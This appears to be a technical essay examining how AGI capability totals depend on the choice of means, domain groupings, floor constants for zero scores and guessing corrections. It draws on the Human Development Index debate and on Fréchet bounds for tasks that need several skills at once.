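### Where one domain ends and the next begins

Hendrycks and colleagues treat storing new memories and retrieving old knowledge as two domains. Earlier versions of CHC theory combined them in one broad ability called long-term retrieval. Psychologists later separated it into learning efficiency and retrieval fluency because evidence suggested they were distinct, as *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* recounts. If the AGI Score had followed the older version, GPT-5 would have had a single memory domain with a score of 20, the average of its 0 for storage and 40 for retrieval.

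The next table shows GPT-5's totals under this grouping and two others. All three use the same marks, with working memory at 50, and take arithmetic means within the domains.

| Grouping | Arithmetic total | Geometric total |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal domains, as published | 58 | 16 |
| Storage and retrieval merged, with 20% of the weight | 58 | 50 |
| Storage and retrieval merged, as one of nine equal domains | 62 | 55 |
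| Retrieval divided into fluency and avoiding hallucinations, as two of eleven equal domains | 55 | 6 |

Merging the two memory domains into one, which leaves nine domains, raises the arithmetic total by 4 points and the geometric total by 39. The second row shows the totals when the merged domain keeps the weight of both old ones. The arithmetic total doesn't change in that row, so its rise to 62 comes entirely from memory's weight dropping from 20% to 11%. The geometric total has already risen to 50, so most of its increase comes from averaging the zero with a 40 before the geometric mean is applied.

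AGI-AUC also rises, from 24 to about 55, with nine equally weighted domains. Fourati's hypothetical "GPT-6?", whose memory storage score he had raised from 0 to 30, also reached 55. Returning to an older classification of human memory would therefore add about as many points as that improvement, with no change in the model.

Dividing a domain can lower a model's total. Someone who thinks hallucination deserves its own domain would give GPT-5 a second zero, and its geometric total would fall to 6.

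The evidence for keeping the two memory domains apart comes from studies of people. *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures*, which maps the links between results on different intelligence tests, supports separating retrieval fluency from the older combined ability. It also raises doubts about how tests measure the other half, learning, but those tests are designed for people and differ from the AGI Score's storage tasks, such as recalling yesterday's conversation. Still, studies like this can establish only that people vary separately in the two abilities. The case for a geometric total also depends on whether lacking one ability should drag down a machine's whole score, which these studies can't settle.

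Additive totals can also change a good deal when an evaluator regroups the domains. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) needed a single value for machine capability in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, which models mathematically how AI use might affect human reasoning. They reduced GPT-5's scores to two groups. Reasoning, working memory and speed averaged 46.7, while knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and both memory domains averaged 66.0. They left out vision and hearing, which belong to neither group in CHC theory.

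Jolakoski and colleagues use a formula that counts the two groups equally and expresses the machine's combined score as a ratio to a human baseline. GPT-5's ratio was 0.543. They then tried assigning domains to the groups differently. Placing vision and hearing in either group changed the ratio by less than 0.03. Moving the two memory domains into the first group raised it to 0.658, and dropping them raised it to 0.719.

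The cause must be the weights, since no geometric mean is involved here. Each group supplies half of the combined score however many domains it contains, so a domain has a weight of 10% in a group of five and 17% in a group of three. Moving the memory domains out of the second group leaves only GPT-5's three best domains there (knowledge, mathematics, and reading and writing), which raises the weight of each from 10% to 17%.

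### When grouping makes no difference

Grouping has no effect if the evaluator uses the same exponent at both levels and keeps the overall weight of every sub-skill the same. Suppose domain i has weight w_i in the total, and sub-skill j has a share v_ij of that domain and a score x_ij. The domain score with exponent p is:

D_i = (v_i1 x_i1^p + v_i2 x_i2^p + …)^(1/p)

To combine the domains with the same exponent, the evaluator raises each D_i to the power p, which cancels the root:

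w_i D_i^p = w_i v_i1 x_i1^p + w_i v_i2 x_i2^p + …

Adding these up over all the domains and taking the pth root gives a single power mean of all the sub-skills, in which each has the weight w_i v_ij. The formula no longer groups the sub-skills by domain. If p is 0, the same argument works with logarithms in place of powers.

Mathematicians call this the chain rule for power means. The mathematics book *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) uses it to measure the biodiversity of a group of islands that have no species in common. A biologist can work out the diversity of the whole group from only the size and diversity of each island.

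The rule explains why the arithmetic total stayed at 58 in the second row of the grouping table. It also means that the 1 in the corner of the two-by-two table is the weighted geometric mean of GPT-5's 47 sub-skill scores, and would be the same if they were grouped into five domains or twenty.

The totals of 31 and 16 depend on how sub-skills are grouped, because they use one exponent within domains and another between them. For example, with arithmetic means within domains and a geometric mean between them, GPT-5's total would be about 1 if every sub-skill were its own domain with its original weight, and 57 if all 47 were in one domain. Other groupings give totals between these limits, and merging two domains never lowers the total, because it replaces a geometric step with an arithmetic one.

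Index designers do mix exponents. The index in *An Italian Gender Equality Index* (2025) has 27 indicators, grouped into 13 sub-domains and 6 domains. It takes arithmetic means of the indicators, then geometric means of the sub-domains and of the domains. The paper also calculates a version with arithmetic means at every level and finds its scores consistently higher, as they must be when the weights are the same. Under the mixed version, moving an indicator to a different sub-domain could change a region's score even if nothing in the region had changed.

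A classical theorem by Kolmogorov, Nagumo and de Finetti identifies which rules allow a group of scores to be replaced by its own average without affecting the total. It covers rules that treat all scores alike, rise whenever any score rises, and return the common value when all the scores are equal. Any such rule that allows the replacement must work by applying some function to each score, taking the ordinary average and then reversing the function. Power means do this with the function x^p, or the logarithm when p is 0. The original theorem assumed that the rule was continuous, meaning that tiny changes in the scores never cause jumps in the total. *N-ary quasi-arithmetic means and families without regularity* (2026) proves that this assumption is unnecessary.

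AGI-AUC fails the replacement test, although each power mean in it passes. Four equally weighted scores of 100, 100, 100 and 0 have an AGI-AUC of about 24 if the zero counts as a true zero. If the scores are split into two pairs, the pair of 100s has an AGI-AUC of 100 and the pair of 100 and 0 has one of about 12. Combining 100 and 12 by the same formula gives 36. An evaluator who used Fourati's AGI-AUC both within and across domains would still get a total that depended on how the scores were grouped.

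The order of the steps causes the trouble, and it is easy to change. For each exponent, the evaluator can take the power mean of all 47 sub-skills with their original weights, and only then average the results from p = -1 to p = 1. The chain rule applies at every exponent, so the boundaries between domains no longer affect the answer. GPT-5's total is then about 17, which is below Fourati's 24, as his upper-bound claim requires, but about twice the 8 that results from first taking geometric means within the domains.

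## How zeros, floors and scales change the total

The geometric mean of 16% that Fourati reports for GPT-5 depends on the floor constant of 0.000001 that replaces the model's zero in long-term memory storage, and that constant was not measured by any test. A floor of 0.01 would have given 39%, and a floor of 10^-12 would have given 4%.

### A number to stand for zero

On a scale from 0 to 1, the product of GPT-5's other nine scores is 0.00907, and the tenth root of that is 0.625. The geometric mean of all ten scores is therefore 0.625 × ε^(1/10), where ε is the floor constant. Each time the evaluator makes ε ten times smaller, the mean falls by about a fifth, so it approaches zero as ε does.

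The table gives GPT-5's results for several floors, in per cent. AGI-AUC is Fourati's average over exponents from -1 to 1, and the last column gives the average over exponents from 0 to 1 only.

| Floor constant (scores from 0 to 1) | Geometric mean | AGI-AUC | Average from p = 0 to p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 39 | 36 | 51 |
| 0.001 | 31 | 29 | 49 |
| 0.000001 | 16 | 24 | 46 |
| 10^-8 | 10 | 23 | 46 |
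| 10^-12 | 4 | 23 | 45 |
| True zero | 0 | 22 | 44 |

The row for 10^-8 is included because Fourati's paper is inconsistent about the scale of the scores. His main formula takes scores from 0 to 100 and uses the constant 0.000001, equivalent to 10^-8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Taken literally, the formula gives a geometric mean of 10%. The published 16% requires scores from 0 to 1, the scale he uses in his appendix. The choice of scale changes AGI-AUC by only about a point.

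Fourati suggests thinking of the constant as a "minimal detectable competence", but the AGI Score can't detect anything that small. Graders award whole points, and memory storage is worth ten, so its lowest score above zero is 10 out of 100. If that were the floor, GPT-5's geometric mean would be 50%, but earning one point for memory storage would give a model the same total as earning none.

With Fourati's floor, that one point raises the AGI Score only from 58 to 59, but it raises the geometric mean from 16 to 50 and AGI-AUC from 24 to about 49. Most of the rise in the geometric mean comes at the bottom of the scale. Going from 0% to 1% in memory storage adds about 24 points to the geometric mean, while going from 1% to 2% adds less than 3. Each of these steps adds 0.1 points to the arithmetic mean.

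Comparisons between models are even more sensitive to the floor. GPT-4 has four zeros, so its geometric mean contains the factor ε^(4/10) and shrinks much faster than GPT-5's as the floor gets smaller. GPT-5's geometric mean is about 4 times GPT-4's with a floor of 0.01, 68 times with 0.000001 and more than 4,000 times with 10^-12, so the ratio is a poor measure of how much better GPT-5 is.

The choice of floor can also change which of two systems ranks higher. With a floor of 0.001, a system that scores 100 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth has a geometric mean of 50, so it ranks above one that scores 38 in all ten. With Fourati's floor, the first system's mean is 25, and it ranks below the second.

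### How far the exponents run

AGI-AUC depends less on the floor than the geometric mean does, but it depends heavily on the range of exponents. For GPT-5, negative exponents contribute less than one point of its 24% score, so AGI-AUC is roughly half the average over positive exponents. Averaging only from 0 to 1 would give 46%, and extending the range to more negative exponents would mostly add zeros to the average.

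The next table compares GPT-5 with Fourati's hypothetical model, which has the same scores except for 30 in memory storage.

| Range of p | GPT-5 | Same scores, memory storage at 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 55 | 60 |
| 0 to 1 | 46 | 58 |
| -1 to 1 | 24 | 55 |
| -2 to 1 | 16 | 53 |

The range hardly matters for the model without a zero. For GPT-5, it changes the total by a factor of more than three.

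Fourati calls the means at -0.5 and -1 "excessively punitive" because they reduce uneven but real progress to almost nothing. The mean of GPT-5's scores is close to zero across half of his range of exponents.

He also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles on which two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. A range from -2 to 1 would give 16%, which is closer still, but that doesn't make the wider range better, because there is no reason to expect a total over ten abilities to equal the score on one kind of puzzle.

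### Units and zeros

Floors are a problem only for some types of mean, because each type requires different properties of the scale. If an evaluator adds ten points to every model's score in one of ten equally weighted domains, every arithmetic total rises by one point and the models stay in the same order. Geometric totals rise by different proportions, with the largest increases for models that scored lowest in that domain, so the order can change.

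Suppose instead that the evaluator halves every model's mathematics score. This might happen if a score of 100 stood for a professional mathematician rather than a well-educated adult, the AGI Score's standard. Every geometric total falls by the same 7%, so the models stay in the same order. The arithmetic totals fall most for the models that were best at mathematics, because halving the scores has the same effect as halving the domain's weight.

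The arithmetic mean requires that a point in one domain be worth as much as a point in another, or that weights make up for the difference. The geometric mean works with ratios, so it requires a scale with a meaningful zero, which measurement theorists call a ratio scale. For example, 20 metres is twice as long as 10 metres, but 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, because zero on the Celsius scale is only the freezing point of water.

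### Averaging the speeds of computers

Computer scientists argued about units when comparing machines, long before people averaged AI benchmarks. They timed several programs on each machine and divided each time by a reference machine's time on the same program. Philip Fleming and John Wallace showed in *How Not to Lie with Statistics* (1986) that the arithmetic mean of these ratios can give contradictory answers.

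Suppose computer X runs two programs in 2 and 40 seconds, and computer Y runs the same programs in 8 and 20 seconds. A higher mean ratio indicates a slower computer.

| | X as the reference | Y as the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean for X | 1 | 1.13 |
| Arithmetic mean for Y | 2.25 | 1 |
| Geometric mean for X | 1 | 0.71 |
| Geometric mean for Y | 1.41 | 1 |

By the arithmetic mean of the normalised times, whichever of X and Y is not the reference machine comes out slower. By the geometric mean, Y is slower by a factor of 1.41 whichever machine is the reference. Fleming and Wallace concluded that the geometric mean is the right average for normalised results. They also recommended adding up the raw times whenever the sum is meaningful.

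James Smith argued in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number* (1988) that a performance figure should track the time a user waits. Someone who runs both programs once waits 42 seconds on X and 28 on Y, so Y is faster for that person even though X has the better geometric mean. The geometric mean gives the same ranking with any reference machine, but that ranking may not match the running times on anyone's actual workload.

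Domain scores have no equivalent of total time, because adding a model's memory score to its vision score doesn't give a quantity that a user experiences. But given Smith's objection, the evaluator still has to say what the total is supposed to predict.

*Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) uses both means to compare 86 AI models on seven benchmarks. Yang and Armour take the arithmetic mean of the benchmark scores and the geometric mean of the energy a model uses per attempt on each benchmark. They chose the geometric mean for energy so that the most energy-intensive benchmarks would not dominate. Energy also has a true zero, which makes the ratios meaningful. A company that ran all seven workloads would still pay for the total energy, as Smith's argument implies.

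### Correcting a score for guessing

On a multiple-choice test, the zero is usually in the wrong place. A model that picks at random among four answers will get about 25% right without knowing anything. Suppose a model knows the answers to a fraction k of the questions and guesses at the rest. Its raw score will be k + (1 - k)/4 on average. Solving for k gives the usual correction, with scores in per cent:

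corrected score = (raw score - 25) / 75 × 100

Correcting for guessing on a four-option test changes a raw score of 40 to 20 and a raw score of 60 to 46.7. The table shows the effect on two models. Model A scores 40 on the four-option test and 80 on a second test with open answers, where guessing hardly helps. Model B scores 60 and 50 on the same two tests.

| | Arithmetic, raw | Arithmetic, corrected | Geometric, raw | Geometric, corrected |
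|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 50 | 56.6 | 40 |
| Model B | 55 | 48.3 | 54.8 | 48.3 |

With raw scores, Model A leads on both the arithmetic and geometric means. After the correction, it still leads on the arithmetic mean but falls well behind on the geometric mean, because half of its 40 came from lucky guesses and the corrected score of 20 is far below its 80 on the other test. The correction can also reorder arithmetic means when models are closer together, because dividing by 75 stretches the multiple-choice scale by a third and gives that test more weight.

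The 17 benchmarks in Fourati's second example have very different chance levels. Each question in Global PIQA, a test of common sense in many languages, offers two answers, so random guessing would score about 50%. Answers in the mathematics contest AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a lucky guess is very unlikely. Fourati combines the raw percentages without correcting for guessing. With that correction, GPT-5.1's 90.9 on Global PIQA would fall to 81.8, while its 94.0 on AIME would barely change.

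The correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random. A model that can rule out two of the four options will guess right half the time, and its corrected score will be one third, as if it knew a third of the answers outright. Tempting wrong answers can push a model's accuracy below 25%, which makes its corrected score negative. The geometric mean can't use a negative score, so the evaluator needs a floor constant again.

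### Zero on a hard test

A model that scores 0% on a test solved none of its tasks, but it may still have some ability in the subject if the tasks were very hard. In Fourati's table, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 88.0 on AIME 2025 and 0.5 on MathArena Apex, a collection of much harder contest problems. GPT-5.1 scored 94.0 and 1.0. An evaluator who used only MathArena Apex for the mathematics domain would record almost no mathematical ability in two models that do very well in a demanding contest.

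The harmonic mean exaggerates small differences between scores near zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro's harmonic mean over the 17 benchmarks is 6.7%, and its score of 0.5% on MathArena Apex accounts for nearly four fifths of the sum of reciprocals used to calculate it. A score of 1.0% there would have raised the harmonic mean to 11.0%, while adding only 0.03 points to the arithmetic mean.

Marking rules can also produce zeros. Yang and Armour limit the length of each model's output and count an answer as wrong if the model reaches the limit before giving it, with no partial credit. A model cut off halfway through a correct solution therefore gets the same mark as one that could not start the problem. They found that a larger limit could recover substantial capability. On a short test, a model can also score zero by chance. A model that can solve 3% of a certain kind of problem has about a 5% chance of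 failing all of 100 such problems.

An arithmetic mean limits the effect of a mistaken zero. If a model should score 5 in a domain but gets 0, its total over ten domains is too low by half a point. Under a geometric mean with a tiny floor, the same mistake can remove most of the total.

### Choosing a zero for human development

All of these problems have arisen publicly with the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes for most countries. The index combines scores between 0 and 1 for life expectancy, education and income per person. UNDP took the arithmetic mean of these scores until 2010, when it changed to the geometric mean because critics had objected that a country could make up for poor health with high income at a constant rate.

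Each score measures how far a country has come from a minimum towards a maximum. UNDP's *Technical note 1. Calculating the Human Development Index* explains that, under a geometric mean, the maximum doesn't affect proportional comparisons between countries, but the minimum does. UNDP therefore looked for "natural" zeros, levels below which a society could not survive. It chose 20 years for life expectancy, no schooling for education and $163 a year for income, the lowest income on record for any country (Zimbabwe in 2008). UNDP's *Human Development Report 2020 technical notes* still use the idea of natural zeros, and the index still used the geometric mean when Urzúa and Vilbert (2024) examined it in *An Oddity in the Human Development Index*.

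Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, found it hard to defend the values that the new formula implicitly put on longevity. Any index that combines income and life expectancy implies how much extra income would make up for losing a year of life expectancy. Ravallion calculated that this amount was $0.51 in Zimbabwe and about $9,000 in the richest countries. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's annual income by 52 cents a person and shortened the average life by a year would therefore raise the country's score. The highest amount was over 17,000 times the lowest, although average income in the richest country was only 460 times that in the poorest.

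The formula shows where the 51 cents comes from. UNDP uses the logarithm of income, so that an extra dollar matters less to a rich country. If Y is income per person and L is life expectancy, the geometric mean stays the same when a country trades one year of life expectancy for this much extra income:

value of a year = Y × ln(Y/163) / (L - 20)

Zimbabwe's income in the 2010 index was $176, barely above the minimum. The logarithm of income divided by the minimum is 0.077, and multiplying that by income gives about $13.50. Dividing by roughly 27, the years of life expectancy above the minimum, gives a value of 50 cents for an extra year of life. With the same minimums and maximums, an arithmetic mean would have put the value at about a tenth of income in every country, or $18 in Zimbabwe. If UNDP had kept the geometric mean but set the income minimum at $100, the value would have been about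 $3.70.

Ravallion blamed the geometric mean for the drop in the value of longevity, and noted that other minimums and maximums would have made the effect smaller. The minimum explained much of the effect in Zimbabwe's case. UNDP had taken it from Zimbabwe's own worst year, so the country was bound to score close to zero.

### The reply, and what it leaves open

Francisco Rodríguez, then head of research at the office that produces the index, replied that the exchange rates don't put a price on life. In *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010), he argues that the HDI measures capabilities, meaning people's opportunities to lead lives they value, not welfare. On his reading, the huge gap between countries shows only that extra income does little for capabilities in a rich country. In a longer version of the reply, he says that a country struck by an HIV epidemic, for example, ought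 to give health more priority than before, but a formula with constant trade-offs would not reflect that.

He also argued that the change made little practical difference. Sub-Saharan Africa's average was 62.3% of the world's under the new formula, against 64.1% under the old one.

Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replied that this position was inconsistent, because UNDP had changed the formula out of dislike for the old trade-offs and so could not consistently call the new ones irrelevant. He agreed that constant trade-offs were a flaw, but pointed to an index by the economist Satya Chakravarty that avoids them without valuing longevity in poor countries so little.

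Ravallion's argument is stronger. Calling the index a measure of capabilities changes what the trade-offs mean, but a government trying to raise its score would still face them.

Two UNDP officials, Klugman and Kovacevic (2011), gave a fuller defence in *Measuring Wellbeing*. They argue that people near the limit of survival in one respect can't make much use of gains in another, since schooling means little to someone who is starving. They also give the same technical reason as Fleming and Wallace, that changing the units of one component doesn't change a geometric ranking. They accept that a country at the minimum on any component gets an index of zero, whatever it achieves elsewhere, and conclude that the minimums should be true subsistence levels.

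In *Recasting Human Development Measures*, Anand (2018) rejects the idea that gains should count for less when a country is poor. He argues that a year of life is worth the same everywhere, and cites Ravallion's finding that Zimbabwe would have needed a life expectancy of 154 years to catch up with the next-lowest country. He recommends returning to the arithmetic mean.

GPT-5's geometric mean also rises less from a gain in one ability when another score is low. Raising its speed score from 30 to 40 adds about 0.5 points while memory storage is at zero, but would add 1.6 points if memory storage were at 30. Anand's objection is strongest for things that matter in themselves, such as years of life. It is weaker for an ability that a system can't use without another one, so its strength here depends on whether speed is of much use to a system with no long-term memory.

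*The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, a later paper on the HDI, concludes that Chakravarty's index has more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but produces less sensible rankings. However, *Functionings, Capabilities and the 2010 Human Development Index* finds considerable agreement between the rankings that the methods produce.

Zeros caused more trouble in a related measure, the Gender Inequality Index, which includes women's share of seats in parliament. Where a parliament had no women, UNDP recorded the share as 0.1%, partly on the grounds that women in those countries have some political influence anyway. Anand asks why it chose 0.1% rather than 0.01%, which would have lowered the women's part of the index by about a third in those countries. He adds that if influence outside parliament counts, UNDP should measure it in every country.

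Anand calls such replacements a "fudge". He argues that if a zero is a valid observation, the analyst should either accept a geometric mean of zero or use another formula. Accepting the zero would give GPT-5 a geometric mean of 0%, whereas Fourati reports 16%. An evaluator who wants to penalise uneven scores without choosing a floor can use an exponent p between 0 and 1. At p = 0.5, GPT-5 gets 50% whether the zero is kept or replaced with Fourati's constant.

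## When the average is an upper bound on competence

GPT-5's ten domain scores have an arithmetic mean of 57%, an AGI-AUC of 24% and a minimum of 0%. Fourati calls his 24% an upper bound on the model's general competence. To check that, we need a definition of general competence, because a number can only be an upper bound on a definite quantity.

Definitions of AGI often describe different quantities. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) concludes that this is true of the AGI Score; Google DeepMind's levels of AGI, which rank systems by performance and breadth; and François Chollet's approach, which measures how efficiently a system learns new skills. A single set of domain scores is similarly ambiguous, since "competence" can mean success on at least three kinds of task.

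### One ability, every ability or any ability

Suppose a model scores 90, 80 and 40 on three skills, where each score is the percentage of tasks needing that skill that the model gets right. The arithmetic mean is 70.

If competence means success on a task drawn at random from the three domains, with each domain equally likely, the model's expected success rate is 90/3 + 80/3 + 40/3 = 70%. The mean then estimates competence rather than bounding it. If some kinds of task come up more often than others, a mean weighted by those frequencies is still the right estimate. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, use a broad version of this meaning. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and measure it as a weighted sum of performance over those environments.

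Some tasks need all three skills at once. To succeed at such a task, the model must get the part that needs its weakest skill right, so its success rate is at most 40%. The arithmetic mean is never below the lowest score, so the mean of 70% is also an upper bound, but a looser one.

For other tasks, any one of the skills is enough. A model might answer a question by remembering a fact, by calculating, or by reading a chart. If it always uses its strongest skill, it succeeds 90% of the time. If it tries all three and can recognise a correct answer, it does at least that well. The mean of 70% is then a lower bound. This depends on choosing well, because a model that picked a skill at random would succeed only 70% of the time.

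The table also applies the three meanings to GPT-5, treating its domain scores as success rates.

| Tasks that make up "competence" | Skills at 90, 80 and 40 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Each task comes from one domain, at random | 70 | 57 |
| Each task needs every ability | At most 40 | 0 |
| Each task needs any one ability | At least 90 | 100 |

GPT-5 gets 0 in the second row because it scores 0 on long-term memory storage, and 100 in the third because it scores 100 on mathematics and on reading and writing. Fourati's 24% is well above the model's success rate on tasks that need all ten abilities and well below its success rate on the other two kinds of task.

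### How far the scores limit the result

The scores alone don't fix the success rate on tasks that need every skill, because that also depends on whether the model's errors fall on the same tasks. They do set limits, known as the Fréchet bounds after the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet. With n skills and success rates s_1 to s_n on a scale from 0 to 1:

max(0, 1 - (1 - s_1) - … - (1 - s_n)) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ min(s_1, …, s_n)

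max(s_1, …, s_n) ≤ P(at least one succeeds) ≤ min(1, s_1 + … + s_n)

A model might attempt 100 tasks that each need all three skills, failing at the first skill on 10 of them, at the second on 20 and at the third on 60. If no two failures fall on the same task, the model fails 90 tasks and succeeds at 10. If the failures overlap as much as possible, they all fall within the same 60 tasks, and the model succeeds at the other 40. If the failures are independent, meaning that failing at one skill doesn't change the chance of failing at another, the model succeeds at 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 28.8% of the tasks.

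| | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three skills succeed | 10 | 28.8 | 40 |
| At least one skill succeeds | 90 | 98.8 | 100 |

Most jobs include both kinds of task. If failures are independent, and each task needs either all three skills or just any one of them, the model's overall success rate is below its mean of 70 only when more than about 41% of the tasks need all three.

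The geometric mean of the three scores is 66, far above 28.8, the success rate on tasks that need all three skills if the skills are independent. That success rate is the geometric mean raised to the power of the number of skills, here 0.66 cubed. The geometric mean is therefore the score that three equal, independent skills would each need to give the same success rate.

The lower limit on success at tasks that need every skill depends only on the arithmetic mean and the number of skills. If three skills average 70, their failure rates add up to 90 however the scores are spread, so the lower limit is 10. With ten domains, the lower limit is above zero only if the mean is above 90, so GPT-5's mean of 57 would not guarantee any success on tasks that need all ten, even if none of its scores were zero.

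Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, use these bounds to interpret memory tests. They gave models a list of pairs, such as variables and their values, and asked for one value chosen at random. This measures average recall, but a program that reads a configuration file needs every value to be right. If a model recalls each of ten values 95% of the time, its chance of recalling all ten is between 50% and 95%, and about 60% if the errors are independent. Recalling each value 99% of the time guarantees at least a 90% chance of recalling all ten.

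### Three requirements on one answer

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution*, measured both the separate and the joint success rates. They gave 20 models tasks in which the instructions, the source text and the required answer could each be in English, Spanish or Chinese. For example, a Spanish speaker might ask for a Chinese summary of English emails. They marked each model's 2,430 answers separately for meaning, language and format, and counted an answer as a success only if it passed all three.

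| | Meaning | Language | Format | Average | Fréchet limits for all three | All three, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 20 models | 89.3 | 90.5 | 88.0 | 89.3 | 67.8 to 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.5 | 90.6 | 79.5 | 87.5 | 62.6 to 79.5 | 67.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 80.0 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 79.4 | 38.2 to 78.6 | 68.1 |

The average of the three marks, for meaning, language and format, is about 15 points higher than the rate of fully successful answers. It also puts Claude Haiku 4.5 8 points ahead of MiniMax-M2.5, although MiniMax-M2.5 produced slightly more answers that met all three requirements. MiniMax-M2.5's failures must have overlapped much more, because if failures on the three requirements were independent, only 50% of its answers would have met all three, compared with 67% for Claude Haiku 4.5. An empty reply, for example, fails all three requirements but counts as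 only one unsuccessful answer.

Claude Haiku 4.5 scores higher on each requirement, so every power mean with the same weights wrongly ranks it above the other model. An evaluator who wants to know the joint success rate has to measure it directly.

### Scores measured one skill at a time

Zhan and colleagues took all three marks from the same answers, so the Fréchet bounds had to hold. Domain scores usually come from separate tests, and a model may use a skill better or worse when a task also needs other skills.

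*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) describes an extreme case. The researchers trained soft prompts, short blocks of learned input that each make an otherwise unchanged model perform one operation, such as editing a name or a total in a record. They then combined pairs of edits that each worked at least 90% of the time alone. If those rates had held when the edits were combined, both would have succeeded at least 80% of the time. When one request asked for both edits, average accuracy was between 1.1% and 7.6%, depending on the model. It was at least 99% when the researchers used two requests, applying the second edit to the result of the first.

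These were small models doing artificial tasks, so we can't infer much from the size of the drop about how GPT-5 combines reasoning with memory. But the same two skills gave nearly perfect or nearly useless results depending on how the researchers combined them, which shows that high scores on separate tests don't guarantee even the lower Fréchet limit.

Multiplying separate scores needs still stronger assumptions. According to *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), the model must do as well on each part of a combined task as it does on that part alone, and success on one part must be independent of success on the other. The paper also proves that joint success can't exceed the success rate on either part, provided both rates are measured in the combined runs.

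The upper limit can therefore be wrong too if it comes from separate tests. Suppose the model scores 40 on pictures alone, but the text around a picture in a real document helps it interpret 60% of them. Its success rate on tasks that need all three skills could then reach 60%, which is above its lowest published score but still below the mean of 70.

### Five conditions for an upper bound

Fourati doesn't define competence as success on tasks that need every ability. On that definition the answer for GPT-5 would be 0. He treats competence as something that a stricter average can approximate, such as a power mean with an exponent below 1. A published arithmetic mean is sure to be an upper bound on competence in this sense if five conditions hold:

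1. The claim concerns joint demands, so that an exponent p of at most 1 is appropriate.
2. The claim gives each domain the same weight as the published total.
3. The scales are sound, meaning that points are comparable between domains and the tests match the difficulty of the tasks in the claim.
4. The domain scores don't understate the model's ability.
5. Untested domains are no stronger than the tested ones.

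If p is at most 1, a power mean of the model's true abilities can't exceed their arithmetic mean with the same weights. That arithmetic mean can't exceed the published mean if the scales are sound and the scores don't understate those abilities. Adding domains where the model is no stronger on average can't raise the arithmetic mean of its true abilities. If any one of these conditions fails, competence can be higher than the published mean, as the model with scores of 90, 80 and 40 shows.

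A client who gives the model only the work it does best gets a success rate of 90%, well above the mean of 70%. The client doesn't need the other skills, so the model doesn't have to combine them.

A user whose work depends mainly on the first skill might give it 80% of the weight and the others 10% each. With those weights, even the geometric mean is 82. The average also isn't necessarily an upper bound on tasks that require several skills at once, if the weak skill isn't one of them. On tasks that need only the first two skills, the model could succeed up to 80% of the time.

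Unsound scales can also mislead when a benchmark is harder than the user's tasks. If the 40 comes from olympiad mathematics but the user needs only arithmetic, the model might get 99% of the user's calculations right. It could then succeed at up to 80% of tasks that need all three skills. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) offers one way to avoid this problem, which is to rate how much each task demands of 18 abilities and estimate a model's level in each ability from how its success changes with the demand. An evaluator can then compare the model's abilities with the demands of a particular task.

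The AGI Score has no such scale. GPT-5's vision score of 40 means it earned four of the ten available points, not that it succeeds at 40% of visual tasks. Applying the Fréchet bounds to GPT-5's domain scores therefore illustrates the bounds but doesn't forecast its performance.

Domain scores can also be too low when an evaluator counts each wrong answer against every skill the question needed. If every test question needed all three skills, and failures were independent, the model would answer 28.8% of them correctly. The evaluator would record 28.8 for each skill and publish a mean of 28.8, although the geometric mean of the model's true abilities is 66. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) counts failures this way and acknowledges that the result is only a lower bound on competence in the individual skills.

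Some AGI Score tests also mix abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues note that theory-of-mind questions need general knowledge as well as reasoning, and that recognising images needs knowledge as well as vision. A test's prompts, tools and software set-up can also lower a score if they elicit the model's abilities poorly. Errors that make a score too high leave the upper bound valid but looser.

The condition on untested domains matters because a test suite may omit something the model does well. If the model scored 100 in an untested fourth domain, the geometric mean of all four scores would be 73, above the published arithmetic mean of 70.

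For tasks that need every ability, fewer conditions are necessary. Changing the weights doesn't change the lowest score, and needing an extra ability can't make a task easier. The published mean is then an upper bound as long as each domain score is at least as high as the model's success rate on that part of the actual tasks.

### What Fourati's argument supplies

Fourati makes a case for the first condition. He argues that mental abilities depend on each other, which is a reason to use an exponent of at most 1, and his range from -1 to 1 fits that limit. He also says that low totals point to fragility "when tasks demand multi-domain coordination", but don't imply a lack of generalisation. His evidence for this claim about joint demands is indirect, since he reports no success rates on tasks chosen because they need several of the ten abilities.

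He keeps the original domain weights when he calculates AGI-AUC, as the second condition requires. The equally weighted averages in his appendix break that condition, so they don't support the bound.

Fourati largely leaves open whether the scales are sound and lists nonlinear scaling as future work. He also mentions that the sub-skills may be mixed together, in which case one weakness could lower several scores and make the total too low.

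His only evidence for the fourth condition is his recalculated domain scores, which suggest that the published ones may be too high. The recalculation accepts the sub-skill marks as given, including any zero that GPT-5 was wrongly given.

Fourati's own caveat about the last condition weakens his wording. He says that a percentage can reflect progress towards AGI only if the tests cover all the essential faculties, and that otherwise the total describes performance only within the tested scope. The ten domains cover a lot, but Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out physical abilities and say that their knowledge tests are selective.

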